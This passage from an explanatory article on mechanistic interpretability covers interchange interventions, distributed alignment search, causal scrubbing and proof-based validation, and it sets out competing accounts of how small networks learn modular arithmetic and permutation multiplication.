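3. Run the algorithm on the base input again, but set S to 9. It now outputs 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Run the network on the base input again, but give the neuron its activation from the source run. If the network also outputs 14, the two agree.

The correct answer is 9 for one input and 15 for the other, so an output of 14 is fairly specific evidence that the neuron acts as a + b. One agreement could still be a coincidence, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and report the share that agree, called the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

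Suppose the chosen neuron really holds b + c, and another neuron holds a. This network also adds perfectly, but it fails three of the following five tests.

| Base | Source | Algorithm's output | Network's output | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 3, 5] | [4, 5, 6] | 9 + 5 = 14 | 1 + 11 = 12 | No |
| [4, 5, 6] | [1, 3, 5] | 4 + 6 = 10 | 4 + 8 = 12 | No |
| [2, 0, 1] | [3, 3, 3] | 6 + 1 = 7 | 2 + 6 = 8 | No |
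| [1, 3, 5] | [1, 7, 5] | 8 + 5 = 13 | 1 + 12 = 13 | Yes |
| [2, 2, 2] | [5, 1, 5] | 6 + 2 = 8 | 2 + 6 = 8 | Yes |

The IIA is 2/5, or 40%. The outputs agree whenever a and c change by the same amount between base and source. If the researcher had used only pairs that differ in b, the IIA would have been 100% and the wrong algorithm would have passed.

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if such agreement holds without exception. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a definition that amounts to the following:

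τ(N with intervention i, on input x) = A with intervention τ(i), on input τ(x)

N is the network, A is the algorithm, and i sets some of the network's activations to chosen values. The alignment map τ translates activations into the algorithm's variables. The equation means that intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. This has to be true for every input and every intervention.

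IIA is a weaker standard because it covers only activations the network produces on real inputs and compares only the final outputs. If a network answers "yes" to everything, any algorithm that also always ends in "yes" will score 100%, no matter how many invented intermediate steps it has.

### Learning where the variables are

A failed interchange intervention may only mean that the researcher looked in the wrong place, as Geiger and colleagues illustrate with a tiny network that computes a logical "and". Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and its two hidden neurons are

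h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂  and  h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. Suppose a researcher treats h₁ as the first input's value. The base input is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), so the algorithm predicts "true" when the first input's value is taken from the source. But copying h₁ from the source run into the base run gives h₁ + h₂ = 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the network outputs "false".

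These weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates the hidden state back, its first coordinate equals x₁ and its second equals x₂. If the researcher then exchanges the first coordinate and rotates the state by 20 degrees again, the sum is 1.88 and the network outputs "true", as predicted. The algorithm was right, but neither neuron corresponded to one of its variables.

In larger networks nobody knows the right rotation beforehand. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that did best at locating variables in the MIB benchmark, learns it by gradient descent, the same step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks. The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many rotated coordinates each variable gets. The new hidden state is then

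h(new) = R⁻¹ [ M R h(source) + (1 − M) R h(base) ]

R is the rotation, and M keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero. The network continues from h(new) to an output. DAS compares this output with the algorithm's output after the corresponding intervention, and adjusts R to reduce the total mismatch:

loss(R) = Σ mismatch(network's output after the exchange, algorithm's output after the exchange)

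The sum runs over many combinations of base and source inputs, and the mismatch is the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives a low probability to the answer the algorithm predicts. The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed. Interchange intervention training, which Stanford AI Lab also describes, instead adjusts the network's weights so that the network follows the algorithm.

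Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on the earlier task of judging whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. Their network had three layers and solved the task perfectly. The table shows the best IIA for each hypothesis in the first layer, for networks with 16 neurons per layer. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Hypothesised intermediate variables | DAS | Best group of neurons by exhaustive search |
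|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 100% | 60% |
| Whether the first pair matches | 90% | 64% |
| Which object comes first | 52% | 50% |

In the third layer, even DAS scored about 50% on the algorithm in the first row, so the separate judgements about the pairs were no longer there to exchange.

DAS trains the rotation to make the hypothesis succeed, so a high IIA means that some rotation makes the network behave like the algorithm, not that a researcher correctly predicted the location. Geiger and colleagues also measured these scores on the training data and reported the best of three runs. The third row of the table is some reassurance, because a search with the same freedom found almost nothing there. They also applied DAS to randomly initialised networks that could not do the task. The IIA stayed at chance in small networks but rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude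 larger than the 16-dimensional input. The restriction to rotations also matters, because a sufficiently flexible alignment map can make almost any algorithm fit.

A subspace can get a perfect score even if it doesn't store the hypothesised variable itself. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car". DAS found a subspace in layer 9 that behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word implies the second. But the researchers could split this subspace almost perfectly (98% IIA) into two parts, one for the identity of each word. The network was storing both words there, and moving both to another run also moves the relation between them. The same check found no such split in the network that compares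 objects, which is better evidence that this network had computed whether the objects match.

### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a test that replaces activations in the network without changing the values in the hypothesised algorithm. The base input [1, 3, 5] and the input [4, 0, 6] both have the partial sum a + b = 4. If a neuron holds a + b, inserting its activation from [4, 0, 6] should leave the output at 9. If the neuron holds b + c instead, the output becomes 1 + 6 = 7.

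Causal scrubbing makes all such replacements at once, for every part of the network. One of Redwood Research's examples is a network that reads three numbers. Parts A, B and C process the numbers, and part D combines their activations. Under the hypothesis, A represents whether the first number is above 3, B whether the second is, and D whether at least one of them is. C and the third number are irrelevant. For the reference input (5, 6, 7), the algorithm works backwards from the output:

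1. Pick a random input that agrees with the reference input about D, such as (8, 0, 4), which also has a number above 3 in one of the first two places.
2. D needs an activation from A. Pick a random input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) about the first number, such as (9, 1, 2).
3. D needs an activation from B. Pick a random input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) about the second number, such as (1, 2, 6).
4. D needs an activation from C. Pick any input, since C should not matter.
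5. Apply the same rule inside A and B. A receives 9 as its first number, but its second and third numbers come from another random input.
6. Compute D from these activations and compare the output with the correct answer for (5, 6, 7).

A part that feeds several others can supply activations from different inputs along different paths. In one of Redwood Research's experiments, a single output combined activations from up to 51 inputs. If the hypothesis is correct, these replacements should preserve the network's performance, because they destroy only information that is irrelevant under the hypothesis.

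The score depends on the network's loss, which measures how bad its predictions are:

loss recovered = (L(baseline) − L(scrubbed)) / (L(baseline) − L(original))

A hypothesis scores 100% if scrubbing leaves the network's performance unchanged and 0% if the scrubbed network performs as badly as the baseline. The score can also fall outside this range.

### Balanced parentheses

Redwood Research first applied the method to a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A balanced string has as many opening as closing parentheses, and no closing parenthesis comes before its partner. The researchers believed that two attention heads check the first condition and a third checks the second. This hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss. But the first two heads also flagged strings as unbalanced if they had equal counts but began with a closing parenthesis. Once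 the researchers added this to the hypothesis, it recovered 93%.

The researchers then made the hypothesis more specific by adding claims about how the heads obtain their information. The score fell to 88% with only the claims about the first two heads, 84% with only those about the third, and 72% with both sets. A more specific hypothesis permits more replacements, so each mistake in it has more chances to lower the score.

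The 72% is less impressive than it sounds. The original loss was 0.0003, the scrubbed loss was 1.22, and the baseline, in which the model's answers are shuffled among the strings, was 4.30:

(4.30 − 1.22) / (4.30 − 0.0003) ≈ 0.72

About 26% of the strings were balanced. Always predicting a 26% chance of balance, whatever the string, would give a loss of about 0.57, less than half that of the scrubbed model. The baseline loss is so high because the model is extremely confident, and confident answers paired with the wrong strings greatly increase the loss. The scrubbed model does better on accuracy, classifying 82% of the strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

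### Induction heads

A companion post, *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, tests a well-known account of how language models continue repeated text. Suppose "Dursley" is split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and has already appeared once in a text. When "urs" appears again, the model should predict "ley". On this account, a head in the first layer marks each token with the token before it, so the earlier "ley" is marked with "urs". An induction head in the second layer then attends to that "ley" because of its mark and copies it.

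The post examines a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. An attention head compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions, and the match determines how much of each earlier position's value it copies. On the standard account, the induction heads' queries and values come straight from the tokens, and their keys come from the head that marks previous tokens. Tested separately, the claims about values, keys and queries recovered 90%, 79% and 51% of the loss, but tested together they recovered only 35%.

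The baseline here was milder than for the parentheses. The researchers ran the induction heads on unrelated text, which raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. When they tested the standard account, the loss fell only to about 0.194. Because the baselines differ, percentages from the two studies are not comparable, although both are called "loss recovered".

The researchers revised the hypothesis four times.

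| Version | Main change | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | None | 35% |
| First revision | All first-layer heads may contribute through their average attention to the current or previous token | 62% |
| Second revision | Queries and keys may use the last three tokens | 76% |
| Third revision | Four first-layer heads run without replacements when they supply queries and keys | 91% |
| Fourth revision | Returns to the second version, but treats three of those heads as if they attended only to the current token when they supply queries | 86% |

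The researchers settled on the fourth revision, although it scored lower than the third, because it makes a more specific claim about what the first-layer heads do. Scores have to be judged alongside how specific the hypothesis is. A hypothesis on which every detail of every part matters permits no replacements, so it recovers 100% but explains nothing. The researchers also used the score to guide their revisions, so the final 86% is a measure of fit rather than a successful prediction. The failure of the initial hypothesis is more informative because that hypothesis was a widely repeated account that they had not adjusted to this model.

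### Where the tests disagree

Neither interchange interventions nor causal scrubbing is simply the stricter test. Each passes some false hypotheses that the other catches.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* includes a case in which scrubbing fails to reject a false hypothesis. The task is to say whether two binary digits differ, and all four possible inputs are equally common. The network returns the first digit, so it is right half the time. A researcher proposes that it returns the second digit. Scrubbing keeps the second digit and picks the first at random, which makes the network's answer random but still right half the time, so the hypothesis recovers the full loss. An interchange test would catch the error, because the network and the proposed algorithm give different outputs on half the inputs.

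Interchange interventions can miss a false hypothesis when researchers exchange only one variable at a time, as early studies did. Suppose a network has five identical parts that each check whether a number is between 5 and 10, and it outputs the majority's answer. Someone wrongly hypothesises that two parts check whether the number is at least 5, two check whether it is at most 10, and one checks both, and that the network answers "yes" if at least four parts do. Exchanging any one part changes neither the network's answer nor the answer the hypothesis predicts, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%. Scrubbing exchanges all five parts at once. For the number 7, it can take the activations of the first two parts from a run on 18, since 18 is also at least 5. But these parts check the whole range, so they now output "no". If the possible inputs are 1, 7 and 18, scrubbing changes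 the correct "yes" for 7 to "no" in 5 out of 16 cases.

Exchanging several variables together, which later versions of the interchange test allow, also shows that this hypothesis is wrong. Scrubbing can still create combinations that interchange interventions cannot, because it may give the same part different activations along different paths. Whether this is an advantage is debatable, because the extra combinations can reveal hidden dependencies but can also push the network into states that no real input produces.

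### Other weaknesses of scrubbing

Scrubbing often worked well when *Practical Pitfalls* tested it on systems with known answers. One system added four digits in a certain order, and the researchers tested all 24 orders as hypotheses. The scrubbed loss was zero for the correct order and grew as hypotheses got more of the intermediate sums wrong.

Averaging caused the trouble in the two-digit example by letting improvements on some inputs cancel worse results on others. This can also happen in a network that does much better than chance. Suppose a network adds a list of numbers but always gives an answer that is 2 too high, and the last number is either −1 or 1. A researcher wrongly proposes that the network ignores the last number. When scrubbing replaces that number at random, the error stays at 2 in half the cases, falls to 0 in a quarter and rises to 4 in another quarter. The average is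 still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100%. Checking the loss on individual inputs would have exposed the problem. Cancellation is more likely when the network makes many errors, because scrubbing can then improve more of its answers.

Scrubbing also treats each part in the hypothesis as a single step. If a researcher proposes that part of a network sorts a list, the test can support this claim but cannot show which sorting method the part uses. To learn that, the researcher has to divide the part further and test a more specific hypothesis.

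Redwood Research lists several other limits. Scrubbing cannot separate two properties that always occur together in the data. It exchanges activations only between inputs that agree exactly, so a hypothesis about a continuous quantity may allow very few replacements. It can also give a hypothesis a better score for leaving out a component. For example, the negative name movers in the indirect object circuit lower the logit of the correct name. Scrambling these heads improves the score on inputs where the model should copy that name, and the improvement can hide damage elsewhere.

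Another objection is that scrubbing is too strict a test of whether something is a circuit. One reply, in the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls*, is that the replacements follow from the hypothesis itself, so they should do little harm if the network has the proposed structure. This is a good answer to anyone who claims to have the complete explanation, but it is less convincing against someone who claims only to have found the most important parts.

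### Checking every step

Both tests judge an algorithm by the output. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) propose also comparing the intermediate steps directly. They divide the network and the algorithm into the same number of steps and use two translations between them. Abstraction turns activations into the algorithm's values, and concretization turns the algorithm's values into activations.

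Their four axioms require agreement on at least a share 1 − ε of inputs, where ε is the permitted error rate.

| What the researcher checks | All steps up to step i | Step i alone |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate values | Run both from the start and compare their values after step i | Give the algorithm the network's translated values from the step before, and compare the results of step i |
| Final output | Let the algorithm do the first i steps, turn its values into activations and let the network finish | Let the algorithm do only step i inside the network |

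For the adding network, the researcher would first check whether the hidden state for [1, 3, 5] translates into a partial sum of 4 and a remaining number of 5. They would then construct a hidden state from 4 and 5 and check whether the network outputs 9. Unlike in an interchange intervention, this hidden state doesn't have to come from another run.

Checking each step alone is not enough, because small errors can add up. If each of 20 steps is wrong on 1% of inputs, the whole algorithm could be wrong on up to 20%, and with 100 such steps it could be wrong on every input. Palumbo and colleagues observe that a well-known earlier analysis of a network for modular arithmetic had checked individual steps but not how their errors accumulate.

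Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to that network and to a new one, a two-layer transformer that solves a logic puzzle called 2-SAT. The task is to decide whether a list of conditions can all be satisfied at once, where each condition requires at least one of two statements to be true. The network was 99.76% accurate on puzzles with ten conditions and up to five variables. According to their interpretation, its first layer sorts the text into conditions, and its second tries out combinations of true and false. Five variables have only 32 combinations, so a small network can do this. They report that their interpretations of both networks satisfy the axioms.

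Researchers still have to supply the two translations for every new interpretation. An abstraction function is much like a probe and carries the same risk of performing some of the computation attributed to the network. Palumbo and colleagues describe the axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

### Fixing the pass mark

IIA, loss recovered and ε are all matters of degree, and the methods don't specify what score counts as a pass. A few months after publishing causal scrubbing, Buck Shlegeris, one of its developers, wrote in Redwood Research's online discussion that he no longer knew how to interpret its scores. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95%, but at the much lower scores he had seen, he couldn't tell whether the explanations were good enough or practically useless. A researcher who picks the standard after seeing such a score could defend either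 conclusion.

One solution is to choose the standard before looking at the results. A researcher can, for example, fix the significance level for the statistical tests of Shi and colleagues, or the largest acceptable error rate, ε, for an axiom. Palumbo and colleagues estimate ε from the share of test inputs that violate the axiom and calculate a confidence interval for it. To show with 95% confidence that ε is at most 5%, a researcher needs at least 59 random test inputs, and 59 are enough only if none of them violates the axiom.

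Shlegeris suggested that researchers could use scrubbing to search for explanations, then judge these by whether they help with another task, such as constructing inputs that fool the model or telling which of two mechanisms it is using. He later became more pessimistic. He thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of any network beyond toy models, and said his team had given up interpretability research partly because of the low scrubbing scores. Another researcher replied that scrubbing had worked reasonably well on many very small networks, and that the published explanation of how one of them does modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

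## What has been established about networks that learn modular arithmetic?

Reverse engineering has gone furthest on the small network for modular arithmetic, whose published explanation held up better than most. Modular addition starts again from zero at a fixed number, the modulus, as hours do on a clock. Modulo 113, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 leaves a remainder of 37 when divided by 113. Researchers have had to revise their explanations of such networks several times, even though they can run them on every possible input and have well-developed mathematics for describing what they find inside.

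In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

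### Addition on a circle

According to Nanda and colleagues, the network places each number on a circle and adds angles. It represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the frequency, which determines how far around the circle each step from one number to the next goes. The attention heads and the MLP then combine the two inputs according to these identities:

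cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The last step compares the result with every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

This value is 1 if c is the correct answer and smaller otherwise, so it can serve as the logit of c.

For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. With k = 1, each step is 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees, so 5 lies at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7. Their cosines are −0.223 and −0.901, and their sines are −0.975 and −0.434. The first identity gives 0.201 − 0.423 = −0.223 (rounded), and the second gives 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. The table shows the resulting logits, along with those from a second frequency.

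| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer leads the nearest wrong answer by 0.38. Adding a second raises the lead to 1.60, because the wrong answers that score close to the right one at one frequency score much lower at the other. With modulus 113, a single frequency would give a lead of only 0.002, since the right answer would score 1 and the nearest wrong answers 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

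### Evidence from the frequencies

The first clue was that the weights and activations rise and fall regularly as the input numbers increase. A Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves, showed that the input weights contain only six of the 56 possible frequencies in more than negligible amounts. Later parts of the network use five of these six. Of the 512 neurons in the MLP, 433 closely follow a single frequency. A weighted sum of the five predicted cosines explains 95% of the variance in the logits.

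Nanda and colleagues then removed frequencies from the logits. Removing any one of the five raised the loss sharply, while removing every frequency except those five lowered it by 70%, a tiny improvement in absolute terms because the original loss was only 0.00000024. Their test of the MLP was more telling. Under the explanation, only ten directions in the MLP's activations matter, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. When the researchers deleted those ten and kept everything else, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability (4.73).

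They also used the explanation to study how the network learned. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the logits, so it tracks the trigonometric algorithm. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those five are removed, so it tracks memorisation, which has no regular pattern and should spread over all frequencies. For the first 1,400 passes, excluded loss fell and restricted loss stayed high, as expected if the network were memorising. Between then and pass 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall as the network gradually built the general algorithm, although accuracy on unseen pairs barely changed. That accuracy improved suddenly afterwards, while weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights, was removing what remained of the memorised solution.

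Barez and colleagues say that such progress measures have been demonstrated most completely for grokking, but they note that the measures usually come from the finished network. Nobody could have computed these two losses during training without knowing which five frequencies the network would end up using. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the jump would happen. A later theory describes grokking as a competition between a circuit that memorises and one that generalises, in which weight decay favours the more efficient circuit. Its developers used it to make two new predictions, both correct, that a network can lose its ability to generalise after gaining it (ungrokking) or gain it only partly (semi-grokking).

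Nanda and colleagues showed that the MLP's output has the required form, but not how its neurons produce it, as *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out. The paper proposes that the neurons carry out numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up its height at many points.

### The pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the trigonometric procedure the clock algorithm and found that similar networks may use another one. They trained two transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. The other had constant attention, so it always gave both inputs the same weight. The clock needs to multiply a function of a by a function of b, which ordinary attention makes possible. With constant attention, the network can only average the two points on the circle before passing them to the MLP:

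(E(a) + E(b)) / 2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) × [cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)]

E(a) is the position of a on the circle. The midpoint's direction depends on the sum and its distance from the centre on the difference. Each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the disc, hence the name pizza. The two algorithms produce different logits:

clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

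Modulo 7, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 give 2. The extra factor is 0.90 for the first sum and 0.22 for the second, so with one frequency a pizza network would favour the right answer about four times as strongly for 5 + 4. On a twelve-hour dial, the method fails completely for opposite numbers because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, though the answers are 8 and 10. Using several circles with different frequencies reduces the problem, because numbers opposite each other on one are not opposite on the next. When Zhong and colleagues tested the network with constant attention, its accuracy was 32.8% with only one circle kept and 91.4% with three.

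"The Clock and the Pizza" distinguishes the two algorithms with a statistic called distance irrelevance, which compares how much the correct answer's logit varies among sums with the same difference a−b with how much it varies overall. A low value means that the logit depends strongly on a−b, as the pizza algorithm predicts. The network with constant attention scored 0.17 and the other scored 0.85. The pizza formula also explained 99% of the variance in the first network's logits when each circle was measured separately.

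The clock formula explained 75% of the same variance, which might have looked like decent support to someone who hadn't considered the pizza algorithm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a similar overlap on artificial data: the components of either algorithm explain 81% of the variance in logits generated by the other. Distance irrelevance separated the two algorithms better. It was at least 0.976 in all the paper's networks trained on addition modulo 31, so they were all clocks by this measure.

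When Zhong and colleagues varied network width and attention strength, the networks switched sharply between the two algorithms. Some ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others arranged the numbers in shapes other than circles. The pizza network also contained three further circles that could have compensated for its weakness on pairs of numbers at opposite points on a circle, but they contributed little to its answers. Zhong and colleagues suspect that these circles were useful earlier in training. A probe would have found the circles but would not have shown that the network barely used them.

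### One account for both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of the same algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits the number to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on.

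A prime modulus has no factors other than 1 and itself, so a network cannot use exact lists of this kind. McCracken and colleagues propose that it uses approximate ones. A neuron with a given frequency is active for answers that lie close together on that frequency's circle, though they may be far apart in counting order. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers in a different way, and the output layer picks the answer consistent with all of them.

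This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 113, their formula implies that six randomly chosen frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the correct logit exceeds every other by more than a tenth of its value. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found the predicted logarithmic growth in clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs, for both prime and composite moduli.

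Clocks and pizzas still differ in how they add. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes a clock as adding angles, which requires multiplication, and a pizza as adding the points themselves, without multiplication. The common account omits this difference as an implementation detail. That account is better for predicting the number of frequencies, but predicting which sums will be difficult for a network requires knowing whether it is a clock or a pizza.

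The clock also extends to multiplication. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that transformers learn modular multiplication as a clock on these exponents. Earlier researchers had reported that such networks use all frequencies without a clear pattern. A regular wave over the exponents would look like that if the numbers were kept in their usual order.

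### Networks that multiply permutations

The numbers in modular addition form a group, which is a set of elements with an operation that combines any two of them into a third and can always be undone. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects also form a group, where the operation is doing one rearrangement after another. Two teams trained the same kind of small network to combine these rearrangements and gave different explanations of how it does so.

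Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. A 5×5 matrix can represent a rearrangement of five objects, with a 1 marking where each object goes. Multiplying two such matrices gives the matrix for doing one rearrangement after the other. The proposed algorithm turns the inputs a and b into matrices, multiplies them, multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes a candidate answer c, and adds up the diagonal. This sum, the trace, counts the objects that end up where they started. The trace is 5 for the right answer, because undoing c returns every object to its place, and at most 3 for any wrong answer.

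A representation is a consistent way of assigning matrices to a group's elements. The network mainly used one with 4×4 matrices, whose trace is one less than the number of objects that end up in their original positions. It also used one that assigns 1 to rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number. In modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the clock is a special case of this method.

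The evidence resembled that for modular addition. These two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits and almost everything in the input weights. Removing the 4×4 product from the neurons' activations raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. But this product accounted for only 11.3% of the variance of the neurons that used the representation. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain in detail how those neurons computed the product. They found the algorithm in all seven groups they studied, but networks that differed only in their random starting weights often learned different representations.

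Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from the products of 1 and −1. They explained the neurons in terms of cosets, which are equal-sized blocks into which a group can be divided. One such division sorts the 120 rearrangements into five blocks of 24 according to where they put object 1.

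Suppose a neuron helps detect whether object 1 ends up in position 5. The first rearrangement moves the object to one of five positions, and the neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 depending on the position. The second rearrangement moves whatever is in one of the five positions to position 5, and the neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on that position. The two numbers add up to zero exactly when the two positions match, which means object 1 ends up in position 5. A positive total activates the neuron, which lowers the score of every answer that puts object 1 in position 5. A second neuron with the signs reversed does the same for negative totals. Twenty-five such checks, one for each combination of object and position, identify the answer.

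In more than 99% of neurons, activations varied less within the blocks of some division than overall, and in most of these neurons they hardly varied within a block. Stander and colleagues also changed the networks in ways that let them make definite predictions from their account.

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Exchange the weights for the first and second input | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% |
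| Reverse both signs | 100% |
| Let neurons respond equally to positive and negative totals | 100%, with lower loss |

The last result is the most striking, because we would not normally expect a network to improve when its neurons' response is replaced after training. The coset account predicts the improvement, since each neuron can then do the work of two. Stander and colleagues say that the matrix account does not predict it.

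The coset account also explains why the logits had matched the matrix account so well. In the coset account, an answer c scores higher the more objects it puts in the same positions as the correct answer does. These are the objects that return to their original places when the correct answer is applied and c is then undone, and the trace in the matrix account counts the same objects. The two mechanisms therefore predict nearly the same outputs.

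Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that each team had seen part of the structure. They found that the network's matrices move the vectors in a small set into one another's positions. For rearrangements of four objects, these vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and each rearrangement turns or reflects it so that the corners change places. The neurons' weights come from the matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. The weights also take the same value for all rearrangements that send a given corner to the same place, which produces the cosets.

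This account explains why networks in the earlier work learned one 4×4 representation much more often than another of the same size. The first permutes a set of five vectors and the second a set of ten. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so the first requires 25 neurons and the second 100.

### Judging explanations by proofs

Wu and colleagues compared the accounts using a standard from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). By this standard, an explanation is good if it yields a short proof that the network reaches a certain accuracy, and if the guaranteed accuracy is close to the real one. Running the network on every input also proves its accuracy, but this takes the longest and requires no understanding of the network. A shorter proof has to use some regularity in the network to cover many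 inputs at once. The proof must assume the worst about anything the explanation doesn't cover, so the guarantee is still true when the explanation is poor, though it may be weak.

Gross and colleagues tested the idea on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks attend much more to larger numbers and copy whichever number receives the most attention.

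| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try all inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's three internal paths separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention depends on a number's size | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five points lower. The third takes even less computation but guarantees a much lower accuracy, because the description of attention is only approximately true. Small errors are a serious obstacle to such proofs. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, the worst possible combination of the errors was far larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. Larger networks have many more places where this can happen.

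For the permutation networks, Wu and colleagues built an idealised network that follows their explanation exactly. They calculated how far the right answer leads in the idealised network and how much the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than the difference, the real network must be right on that input. They trained 100 networks on rearrangements of five objects. The proofs based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and took about a third as long as trying every input. For most of the other networks, the proofs guaranteed 0%. Many of these networks lacked the proposed structure when inspected, so their 0% guarantees reflected a real gap in the explanation.

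Proofs based on cosets guaranteed only that each network's accuracy was at least 0%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this is weaker evidence against the coset account than it appears, because they had to turn an informal explanation into a proof themselves, and a more favourable translation might have given a better bound. For example, the coset account doesn't specify how large a neuron's activation should be when the two inputs fail to cancel. The matrix account left the neurons' computation unexplained, so it gave no useful guarantee either.

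Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that could not have been using the coset algorithm, and the results pointed in the same direction. Passing those tests was therefore only weak evidence for cosets, although failing them would have been strong evidence against. By contrast, a proof that gives a tight guarantee strongly supports an explanation, but failing to find one is little evidence against it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) identifies another advantage of proofs, which is that they favor explanations that are simple as well as accurate.

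### Addition in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number both by its size, along a line, and by its position on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, for example, all numbers with the same last digit share the same point. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a helix too.

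To test whether the models use the helix, they fitted one to the hidden states and patched the fitted values into runs on other sums. The table shows how much this raised the logit of the correct answer in GPT-J, at the layer where it worked best. For comparison, they also patched in the complete hidden state, and a summary that keeps only the nine directions along which the hidden states vary most, to match the helix's nine dimensions.

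| Task | Complete hidden state | Nine main directions | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
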